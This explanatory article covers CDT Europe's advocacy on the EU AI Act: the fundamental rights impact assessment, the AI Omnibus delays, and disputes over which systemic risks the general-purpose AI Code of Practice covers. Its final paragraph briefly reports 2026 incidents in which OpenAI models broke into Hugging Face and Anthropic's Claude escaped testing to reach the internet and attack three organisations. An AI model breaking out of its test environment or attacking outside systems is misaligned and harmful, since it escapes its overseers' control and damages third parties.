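# Alexandra Reeve Givens and CDT Europe on the EU AI Act and transatlantic AI rules

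## CDT Europe and the law it set out to influence

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a non-profit advocacy organisation in Washington that works on civil liberties in technology policy, such as privacy, free expression and limits on government surveillance. It is nonpartisan and was founded in 1994, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders. Its Brussels office, CDT Europe, tries to influence European Union law in the same field, including the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024.

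Alexandra Reeve Givens became CDT's president and chief executive on 11 May 2020. She had been the founding executive director of an institute for technology law and policy at Georgetown Law and, before that, a chief counsel with the US Senate Judiciary Committee, according to *CDT names president, CEO*, a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

CDT Europe describes itself on its *Europe Office* page as an international non-profit under Belgian law, with its own board and a first full year of operation in 2020. Because it is a separate legal entity, a position it took on the AI Act is not automatically one that Givens has voiced, or vice versa.

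The office runs one programme on online expression, one on surveillance and security, and one called Equity & Data, which covers AI (CDT Europe, 2025). The stated aims of Equity & Data include getting developers and users of AI to assess and address human rights risks, and securing explanations and remedies for people affected by automated decisions. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe's deputy director and counsel, leads the programme. She also oversees the office's work on the Act, according to her speaker's biography for a Brussels data protection conference, CPDP's *Laura Lazaro Cabrera*. Asha Allen heads the office as director and secretary general, according to MFRR's *Asha Allen*. While the EU was still negotiating the law, Iverna McGowan was director, and Rachele Ceraulo and Vânia Reis helped write the office's regular bulletin on AI.

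### Who pays

According to unaudited figures in CDT's *Financials*, the US organisation took in $10.5 million in 2024. Foundations supplied 56% of that and corporations 24%, or about $2.5 million. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, together roughly a tenth of the year's income or more. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Several of these companies develop the general-purpose models that the AI Act regulates, so their funding is relevant when assessing CDT's views on those models. CDT says its funders have no influence or control over its projects or priorities.

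CDT Europe says that it accepts no donations from private companies. That statement accompanies a list of its funders for 2022, all of them philanthropic, including the Open Society Foundations and the Mozilla Foundation. It covers only donations to the Brussels body, and leaves open whether any of the parent organisation's income, about a quarter of which is corporate, reaches Brussels. More recently, the European AI & Society Fund announced a two-year grant of €120,000 in *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI to serve*. The grant pays for CDT Europe to monitor how the EU carries out the AI Act and to help other civil society groups take part.

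### How the Act came about, and where outsiders could act

An EU law of this kind starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. An advocacy group can respond to the Commission's consultations before and after a draft appears. It has good reason to start early, because everyone afterwards works by amending the Commission's text, and adding anything the draft omits means persuading a majority. The 2021 draft lacked two provisions that CDT Europe wanted: a right to a remedy for people harmed by an AI system, and a requirement that organisations using high-risk systems assess the effect on fundamental rights.

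The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then considered the draft separately. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Ceraulo and Reis (2023) explained that month in *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin* how the two positions differed. The Council had exempted police and migration authorities from several duties, including registering their systems in a public database. Parliament had lengthened the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and had added a duty to assess effects on rights, which the draft had lacked.

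At this stage a group can propose amendments to members of Parliament or try to persuade a national ministry. Ceraulo and Reis attribute Parliament's longer list of high-risk uses to "extensive pressure from civil society". This is an advocacy group's account of what advocacy achieved, and it credits civil society at large, so it is weak evidence of what CDT Europe achieved alone.

Next, negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. The AI Act trilogues opened on 14 June 2023. In the bulletin's July issue, Ceraulo and Reis listed further sessions for 18 July, 3 October and 26 October, with as many as 13 technical meetings on details over the summer. CDT Europe called the trilogues opaque and asked the negotiators to consult civil society experts.

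Outsiders can still publish demands at this point and suggest wording to the negotiators. In June CDT Europe called for a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities. In July it was preparing a paper on how to define an "AI system", because it found both Parliament's and the Council's definitions vague enough to leave dangerous loopholes. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023.

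Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024. The Council also had to adopt it, and did so on 21 May. The law's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives both dates. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, a few weeks before it entered into force.

After the Act entered into force, its provisions began to apply in stages. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission said its AI Office and national authorities would begin enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

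Meanwhile, the lobbying moved to documents that far fewer people read. The Commission writes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. The Code of Practice of 2025 spells out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. European standards bodies turn the requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications, which companies can follow to show that they comply. An advocacy group can comment on drafts or send experts to committees, though this takes more technical staff time than a campaign over a vote in Parliament. The AI Omnibus of 8 July 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) amends the Act and postpones its high-risk duties, so groups that had won a clause in 2023 had to defend it again.

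Article 67 of the Act gives civil society one formal place, on an Advisory Forum that gives opinions and recommendations to the Commission and to the AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives. The Commission announced the Forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026, chosen from more than 700 applications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group with a seat on the Forum, counted 36 registered non-profits among them, about a fifth. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL also complained that the selection ended nine months after applications closed. The Forum therefore came too late to advise during the Omnibus negotiations. CDT Europe had signed an April 2026 letter about the delay, which ECNL organised with more than 35 organisations and researchers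 (ECNL, 2026).

It is unclear whether CDT Europe has a seat on the Advisory Forum. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* lists only the permanent members, such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and a separate register lists the others. A seat would only allow CDT Europe to advise, not to make decisions. The Act's other advisory body, the Scientific Panel, consists of experts who serve in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so an organisation cannot join it. CDT Europe does work from outside these bodies by publishing analyses, signing joint letters and bringing other groups together.

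### What the Act regulates

The Act takes what its drafters call a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties on uses of AI that pose more danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CDT Europe has repeatedly warned about the limits of this approach and argued for a law that starts from people's rights. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the articles as the EU first adopted them.

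The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as building a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Parliament had included this ban in its 2023 position.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the Act's main requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants.

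The institutions disagreed about whether every listed system should count as high-risk. The Commission's draft said that it should. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have let developers judge whether their system posed a significant risk, provided that they notified an authority, which could object. The final Article 6 combines elements of all three positions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the developer makes and documents that judgement. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. Software that scores applicants on their work history does this, so its developer would struggle to argue that it is not high-risk.

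Transparency duties address a different worry, that people may not know what they are dealing with. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the law, connects this duty with the risk of impersonation or deceit. The categories can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would fall under both the transparency duty and the high-risk rules.

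The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which legislators added to the Commission's first draft as generative AI spread. The Act defines such a model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. A large language model is the standard example. These models are hard to place in a law that grades risk by use, because the same model may draft a birthday greeting in one product and assess a loan application in another. The Act therefore attaches some duties to the model itself. Its developer must, among other things, keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce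 that risk.

### One hiring tool, two sets of duties

Most of the Act's duties fall on either a provider or a deployer. Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it under its own name. The firm is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. Before the first sale, it will also have to complete a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

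A supermarket chain that buys the tool and uses it to shortlist applicants is the deployer, a term that covers any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The chain must follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the tool's logs and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If the tool runs on a large language model from a third company, that company is the provider of a general-purpose model and must give the software firm enough information to build on it responsibly.

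These roles can shift. If the chain puts its own brand on the tool, the Act treats the chain as the provider. An employer can also become the provider by using a general chatbot to rank applicants, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend.

The supermarket can see whom it turns away but has little means of inspecting the training data. The software firm knows how it trained the tool but never meets the supermarket's applicants, so a provider's checks before sale may miss harm that arises only in a particular workplace or among a particular group of applicants. That is the practical case for making deployers carry out their own assessment. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers, chiefly public bodies, but not from a private supermarket hiring its staff.

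## Fundamental rights in the Act and the duty to assess them

A private supermarket does not have to carry out the assessment because the Act is a compromise between risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under a risk-based law, a company works out which risk class its product belongs to and has few further duties if that class is low. A rights-based law starts from the rights of the person affected, such as the rights to privacy and to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Anyone who interferes with those rights must justify doing so, whatever the system's risk class.

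CDT Europe argued for a rights-based law. Ceraulo and Reis gave its reasons only briefly in July 2023, but the worry can be reconstructed. Any list of dangerous uses will miss some, and the harm a system does depends on where people use it. In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Avaaz published a month later, Lawrence-Archer (2023) imagined software that estimates how well a person solves problems. The software is harmless when it sets the starting level in an online game, but harmful when it sorts applicants for government jobs.

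The best reply is that the Act takes its method from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against known requirements before selling it. That works only if the firm can tell in advance which requirements apply. Whether an interference with someone's rights is proportionate depends on facts that the maker of a CV tool does not have, and a court may not settle the matter until years after the sale. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, complained that makers of machinery and medical technology were struggling even with the Act's existing high-risk categories, and a test with no categories would be harder still for them.

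This reply is convincing for providers but much less so for deployers. A welfare agency knows who its claimants are and what happens to those the software flags, so it can consider how the system might affect their rights before switching it on. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a hybrid of this kind because the Act's categories determine who must do one, while its questions come from the Charter. Ceraulo and Reis expected it to make both public and private organisations more accountable.

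### CDT Europe's positions in 2023 and its verdict in 2024

The dispute over how to define AI was part of the same argument, because the Act imposes no duties for a system outside the definition, however much harm it does. The Commission's draft had listed techniques in an annex, including machine learning, statistical methods and logic-based systems. The Council narrowed this to machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based systems that turn inputs into outputs by inference. Parliament preferred the OECD's wording, which covers machine-based systems with varying degrees of autonomy. CDT Europe thought neither version captured the full range of ways AI systems can operate. Spain, which was then chairing the Council, thought by contrast that Parliament's text was too broad.

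The final definition of AI combines Parliament's reference to varying levels of autonomy with the Council's reference to inference, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Suppose a city flags suspicious welfare claims with a points table that officials drew up by hand. An error in either the table or a trained model could make a claimant lose her benefits, yet the table probably falls outside the Act. A defender of the definition would answer that data protection and administrative law already govern such a table, and that a law on AI needs some limit on its scope.

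When Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Lazaro Cabrera called the Act "a mixed bag" for human rights advocates. She welcomed the prominence it gives to privacy and other rights, but saw too many exemptions that could put people at serious risk, especially those in vulnerable situations, such as at borders. Her comment appears in *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights*, a newsletter in which CDT, the Washington parent, also warned about facial recognition and national security.

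The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places but permits it for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The fear was that these exemptions would "swallow the rule". A court or independent authority must normally approve each use, and the police must first have completed a FRIA. How much the ban restricts police will therefore depend on how strict these courts and authorities are.

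The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security, so they need no approval or fundamental rights assessment under it. CDT warned that governments could over-exploit this exemption. The Act does apply at borders and classes many migration systems as high-risk, but authorities register them in a non-public part of the EU database.

### What Parliament proposed and what survived

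In July 2023 Ceraulo and Reis reported that the Council had shown some willingness to accept a fundamental rights impact assessment, although its position didn't include one. Parliament's version, then numbered Article 29a, was far more demanding than the one negotiators eventually agreed on, Article 27 of the EU AI Act.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every deployer of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure | Public bodies and private providers of public services, with the same exception; any deployer that scores credit or prices life and health insurance |
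| Outside input | Six weeks for equality bodies, consumer agencies and others to respond; smaller firms exempt | None required |
| Compliance with rights law | Deployer must verify it | Not a listed element |
| Environmental harm | Deployer must assess it | Not a listed element |
| Dealing with harm | Detailed plan to mitigate it | Measures to take if it occurs |
| If no plan is possible | Deployer must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
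| Telling the regulator | Yes, except for smaller firms | Yes, with the results |
| Publication | Summary, from public authorities and the largest platforms | None under Article 27 itself |

Public authorities still have to enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, under a separate part of the Act. Parliament had also wanted deployers to involve representatives of the people affected "to best extent possible", but the final preamble only suggests that they could. A six-week consultation would delay an organisation that wants to start using a tool, and Parliament acknowledged this by exempting smaller firms. But without outside input, the deployer alone decides which harms to record.

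### A city looking for fraud and an employer reading CVs

A city might buy software to score welfare claims for likely fraud. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. If the score feeds into those decisions, the city must complete a FRIA before it first uses the software. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud does not apply here because it belongs to the entry on credit scoring.

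The city begins the assessment by describing where the system's score enters the handling of a claim and what an investigator does with it. It must then state how long and how often it will run the software, perhaps every month for three years. Next it must identify the people likely to be affected, who include claimants and the partners and children who live on the same money. Some claimants, such as people with irregular earnings, may get high scores more often than others.

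The city must set out the specific risks of harm to these groups, taking into account what the provider has told it about the system. For example, a wrong flag might hold up a payment that someone needs for rent. The city must also describe how its staff will oversee the software in line with the provider's instructions, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how a claimant can complain.

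A Dutch case shows why the questions about groups and harms matter. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a research summary for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, SyRI relied on proxies for ethnicity and disproportionately targeted migrants and people on low incomes. A Dutch court found it incompatible with the right to privacy. An honest answer to Article 27's questions would have revealed the disproportionate targeting before any claimant came under suspicion, but a careless one would have missed it, and nobody outside the agency would have had to read the draft.

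Once the assessment is complete, the city sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must design. The city does not have to wait for approval. A deployer may skip this notice if the authority has allowed a system onto the market under an emergency procedure, for instance for public security. In similar cases later, the city can rely on its earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update the information when something relevant changes.

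A private employer's CV-screening tool is also high-risk, but the employer generally does not have to carry out a FRIA, because outside credit and insurance the Article 27 duty depends on who the deployer is. A city that uses the same tool to hire clerks must carry one out. A private hospital that uses it to hire nurses probably must too, because it provides a public service and the article does not limit the duty to tools used on patients. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the same thing in all three cases.

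One argument for drawing the line here is that a job applicant can try another employer, while a welfare claimant cannot go to another welfare office. The argument is weaker when hundreds of employers buy the same tool, because the applicant may meet the same bias at each of them. Parliament's version would have covered all of these employers.

### Does the duty repeat existing assessments?

Opponents of the FRIA argued in 2023 that it duplicated the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the latter before any processing of personal data likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Lawrence-Archer examined this objection at length and rejected it.

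He first argued that the duties have different triggers. Police who use anonymised crime statistics to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol may over-police minority areas without processing anyone's personal data, and the GDPR then requires no assessment. He also argued that an AI system can be high-risk under the Act even if its data processing is not high-risk under the GDPR, as with software that only schedules job interviews.

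His other main point was that regulators' practical advice focuses on data security, even though the GDPR refers to "rights and freedoms" in general. Under official guidance, these may include non-discrimination or freedom of speech. The Irish regulator's examples of risk included improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by a biased algorithm. Lawrence-Archer conceded that he could not prove that organisations neglect other rights, because they hardly ever publish these assessments.

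His opinion supports Parliament's draft better than it supports the final law. He counted broad consultation and the ban on deploying a system with unmanageable risks among the FRIA's advantages, but the negotiators dropped both. Some of his examples, such as surge pricing for train tickets, are not listed in Annex III, so they would not require a FRIA. The deployers that Article 27 covers, such as welfare offices and banks, nearly always process personal data and so are also subject to the GDPR. The GDPR is more demanding in one respect, because it requires an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not list.

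The two assessments overlap considerably but not completely. A FRIA must look at harm to anyone affected, including people whose data the deployer never handles. The regulator normally receives the results of a FRIA, whereas the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the regulator only when the risk would be high without countermeasures. The sensible remedy for the overlap is to let deployers reuse their work. Parliament's draft had already allowed for this by having them carry out the two assessments together.

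### Finding a harm without having to prevent it

People who wanted a stronger duty raise a second objection. A city could write in its FRIA that the software will wrongly flag many migrants, send the form to the regulator and start using the software the next day without breaching Article 27. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in research for CECU, call the FRIA a self-assessment with few procedural requirements and warn of a "tick box culture". The penalty for skipping an assessment is also uncertain. It depends largely on national law, because the Act's list of EU-wide maximum fines covers deployers' general duties but leaves out Article 27.

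The objection is correct about Article 27 but overstated about the Act as a whole. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to alert the provider and the regulator, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond an acceptable degree. A city that has recorded such a danger in its own FRIA would find it hard to claim later that it had no reason to think so. Discrimination law also still applies. But the final text lacks Parliament's simple rule that a deployer with no workable plan against the harm may not start using the system. Without it, a regulator or a claimant may have to show the danger after people have already lost money.

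### The civil-society template

The law gives little guidance on how to do a FRIA well, so civil society groups wrote their own method. ECNL led the drafting of "FRIA fit for the AI Act", and CECU names CDT Europe among the organisations that helped to draft it or gave input. The draft requires a team from several disciplines and a written justification for every decision about a risk's level or mitigation. Having to explain even a low risk rating makes it harder for deployers to treat the assessment as a formality.

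In December 2025, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published the finished version of *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*. They wrote it mainly for public authorities and insist that the assessment should inform the decision to deploy instead of justifying it afterwards. According to ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, the method has a separate phase for that decision and for public reporting, followed by monitoring. The guide thus recommends as good practice much of what Parliament had failed to make law. Its acknowledgements credit AlgorithmWatch, another advocacy group, with much of the questionnaire and thank "numerous civil society colleagues" without naming CDT Europe, so it is unclear how much CDT Europe contributed.

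### What the AI Omnibus changed

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed it. Under the adopted Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The FRIA concerns Annex III systems, so it is delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

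When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it blamed slow implementation by member states and said that companies needed time to adapt, Euronews (2025) reported. The preamble to the adopted law adds that technical standards were late and that going ahead without them would raise costs. Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties of providers, who would use them to show that their systems comply. They are a weaker reason to postpone the FRIA, which a city can write without any technical standard. But the city does need information from its provider, as well as a regulator to receive the results. Because the Omnibus also postponed the provider's duties, starting Article 27 on time would have left deployers short of information.

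The rules are looser for systems already in use. A bank whose credit-scoring software was on the market before December 2027 owes no FRIA unless the software's design changes significantly. The preamble extends this to further copies of the same model, so a bank that buys an unchanged older product in 2029 may also be exempt. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a city that starts scoring welfare claims in early 2027 could do so for more than three years before anyone has to assess the effect on claimants. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems, but the later start date lets many more of them qualify. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that providers will rush products to market before the cut-off.

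The wording of Article 27 changed only slightly. Under the 2024 text, a FRIA was to "complement" an existing data protection assessment. Where that assessment already meets one of Article 27's obligations, a deployer may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), written by a coalition of digital-rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the FRIA to data protection risks. ECNL, a member of the same coalition, is less concerned, because it had recommended cross-references in its own guide and notes that deployers must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. The new text supports ECNL's reading, though much will depend on whether the AI Office's questionnaire covers harms that a data protection assessment tends to miss.

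The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other rights watchdogs obtain documents under the Act. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and request the documents from the deployer where necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to approach the deployer directly.

According to ECNL, some in industry had wanted the FRIA abolished. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for large technology companies, called the postponement "the bare minimum" and regretted that negotiators had rejected other simplifications. CDT Europe's response is less clear. Its May bulletin (CDT Europe, 2026) described "a defining month for EU AI governance" and reported the deal alongside new draft guidance on high-risk systems, but did not judge the deal. CDT Europe's view of the delay can't be inferred from the objections of ECNL and EDRi.

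## Which risks of general-purpose models should count

The duty on cities and banks has not yet begun, but the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Article 3 of the Act defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model.

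Discrimination easily meets most of this definition. It violates a fundamental right, and a biased model can spread its bias to thousands of products. But small, cheap models discriminate too, so the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced ones. CDT Europe and the experts who drafted the Code of Practice disagreed mainly about how strictly to read the word "specific".

They fought over which risks the Code should cover because the Act's definition doesn't specify what a company should test. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that a developer that refuses must show its compliance another way. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to sign in July 2025 and Meta refused, according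 to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary of the process. A signatory can still break the law by ignoring a systemic risk that the Code omits, but it has much less reason to look for such risks.

### CDT Europe's case against the first list

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and their first draft came out on 14 November 2024. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, the draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

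In its submission, CDT Europe expected providers to concentrate on the risks listed in the draft, and perhaps to read their order as a ranking, even though the drafters did not mean the list to be exhaustive. This expectation is sound because the draft required signatories to base their risk assessment on the list, as A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* confirms.

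CDT Europe's second premise was that there was little evidence for the risks at the top of the list. It focused on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. It cited a research survey and a US government report that had found little evidence that models add much danger in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also considered loss of control still too vague a concept for anyone to know how to measure.

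The evidence for other harms was much better. CDT Europe could cite studies of language models that judged people by their dialect, repeated racial myths about medicine or showed bias in hiring tests. Researchers had extracted training data from image models, which is a privacy problem when the data is personal. Child-protection groups had documented AI-generated sexual-abuse imagery. Yet the draft's list put discrimination last, and CDT Europe complained that it left out privacy and sexual-abuse imagery.

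Its last premise was that resources are limited, especially at small firms and open-source projects, so effort spent on a speculative danger leaves less for a documented one. It concluded that the drafters should reorder the list of risks from least to most speculative, or state that the order meant nothing.

The argument is weakest where it ranks risks by the strength of the evidence for them. The Act defines risk by both probability and severity, which CDT Europe accepted, but this ranking leaves severity out. Evidence may be thin because a danger is small or because nobody has yet run a good test. A modest chance of mass deaths may deserve more of a company's attention than a well-documented harm that it can correct later.

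The premise about resources is also weaker than it looks. In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's final Code, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A company that can pay to train one of the world's most advanced models can probably afford to test it for both bias and weapons knowledge.

### Wider for discrimination, narrower for speech

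CDT Europe also wanted firms that build on a model to learn much more about it. Under the draft, providers would give the AI Office a description of their tests and the results, but would not have to give these firms either. A company making a CV tool might therefore never find out whether the model's provider had tested for bias, or what it had found. CDT Europe asked that providers give these firms the results, the reasons for choosing those tests, and an account of what they had done about any problem.

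CDT Europe objected to a compulsory acceptable use policy for open-source models. Such a policy sets out what users may not do with a model, and the Act requires providers to disclose one only if it applies. Most open-source licences allow people to use software for any purpose, so a compulsory policy would have pushed open-source developers away from standard licences.

CDT Europe was also concerned about free expression, which the draft did not mention by name. It feared that vague definitions would lead companies to block lawful speech. Work on a vaccine can resemble work on a biological weapon, every election campaign tries to persuade people, and what counts as disinformation often depends on one's politics. CDT Europe therefore asked for narrower definitions of such risks, and for safeguards that don't depend on analysing content.

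Yet it wanted a broader definition of discrimination. It asked the drafters to drop the word "large-scale", because companies might neglect harm to a small minority. It also asked them to drop "illegal", because EU equality law leaves out some grounds on which people suffer discrimination, such as social and economic position.

CDT Europe's position is consistent if definitions are judged by how much speech they put at risk, though it can seem to want strict definitions for other people's risks and a loose one for its own. A vague definition of disinformation gives a company a reason to suppress what people write. CDT Europe's definition of discrimination covered decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it would mostly give a company a reason to check how its model treats applicants and borrowers, which puts far less speech at risk.

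CDT Europe defended dropping "illegal" by arguing that the other risks did not depend on illegality either. It then weakened that argument by asking the drafters to narrow several of those risks because they reached lawful activity. Dropping "large-scale" also fits poorly with the Act, whose definition of systemic risk requires a harm that can spread at scale. CDT Europe answered that a widely used model already has that reach.

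### How discrimination became optional

In March 2025, however, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) cut the list of compulsory risks to cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy and sexual-abuse imagery. Companies had to assess a risk on this second list only if they judged it to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

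The drafters said they had kept the risks that were specific to such capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the Act dealt better with the rest. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they also argued that a model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so downstream firms should be responsible for applications that violate rights. This argument has some merit, because whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair depends on the job and on who applied, and the model's provider doesn't see that information.

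CDT Europe answered on 18 March in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that many products built on a model are not high-risk, so the Act may impose no rights-related duties on anyone downstream. Where a product is high-risk, its provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or technical information, and it cannot redesign somebody else's model. Few deployers have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, and the EU's Digital Markets Act requires no rights assessment.

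CDT Europe's best point was that the draft made providers document how they looked for bias in their training data but did not make them share this with downstream firms. A downstream firm can hardly correct a bias that the provider found but did not disclose. The claim about redesign goes too far, because a maker of CV-ranking software can choose another model, or test the rankings and adjust them. Providers should test a model's general tendencies, and downstream firms should test what happens in their own setting.

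CDT Europe also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This finding is a problem for the drafters, but it concerns one kind of bias, and a harm that grows with a model's size is not necessarily specific to the largest models.

The Parliament and Council representatives who had negotiated the Act joined in with a letter, published on 25 March, to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. CDT Europe, ECNL and the Ada Lovelace Institute signed a coalition letter to her, *Civil society's urgent warning*, which drew on the negotiators' letter to argue that a model's reach alone can make a risk systemic. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they meant, but the text they agreed contains the word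 "specific", and a court would start with that text. CDT Europe could reply that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks.

On 28 March, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) took the argument to a wider audience in an op-ed, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. They wrote that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Caroli had helped write the Act as a Parliament staffer. The op-ed contained little evidence of this pressure, including an unnamed workshop participant's call for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

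The final Code of July 2025 is a compromise. The same four risks remain compulsory and are now called "specified" systemic risks. But a company must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and sexual-abuse imagery.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
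| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed last | Optional | Company must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Privacy, sexual-abuse imagery | Missing, according to CDT Europe | Optional | Company must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

### A model that marks applicants down for their dialect

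Suppose a large language model rates job applicants lower when their writing shows traces of an ethnic minority's dialect. The model's provider has signed the Code, and a software firm has built a CV tool on the model.

The first draft would have required the provider to assess the risk of discrimination. But according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*, the draft meant illegal discrimination. EU equality law protects ethnic origin but doesn't mention dialect, so the provider might have tested how the model treats applicants who state their ethnicity, found nothing wrong, and stopped. CDT Europe's wording would have closed this gap, because a hiring decision seriously affects the applicant whatever the legal ground.

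The third draft would have let the provider stop earlier. The provider could have reasoned that older and smaller models show the same prejudice, concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, and left it out. The outside evaluators might not have caught the omission, since they only had to examine risks the provider had selected.

The final Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires the provider at least to list discrimination as a candidate. The provider must then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If its own tests show the prejudice getting worse as its models grow, it will struggle to deny this. Once it counts the risk as systemic, it must analyse the risk, set criteria for what is acceptable and hold the model back if the model fails them.

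If the provider decides instead that the bias is common to all models, it has no further duty to address it under this part of the Code. The applicant then depends on the software firm, which must check its training data for bias from December 2027.

### The "speculative" risks in 2026

CDT Europe's doubts about the risk of cyberattack now look less justified. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September.

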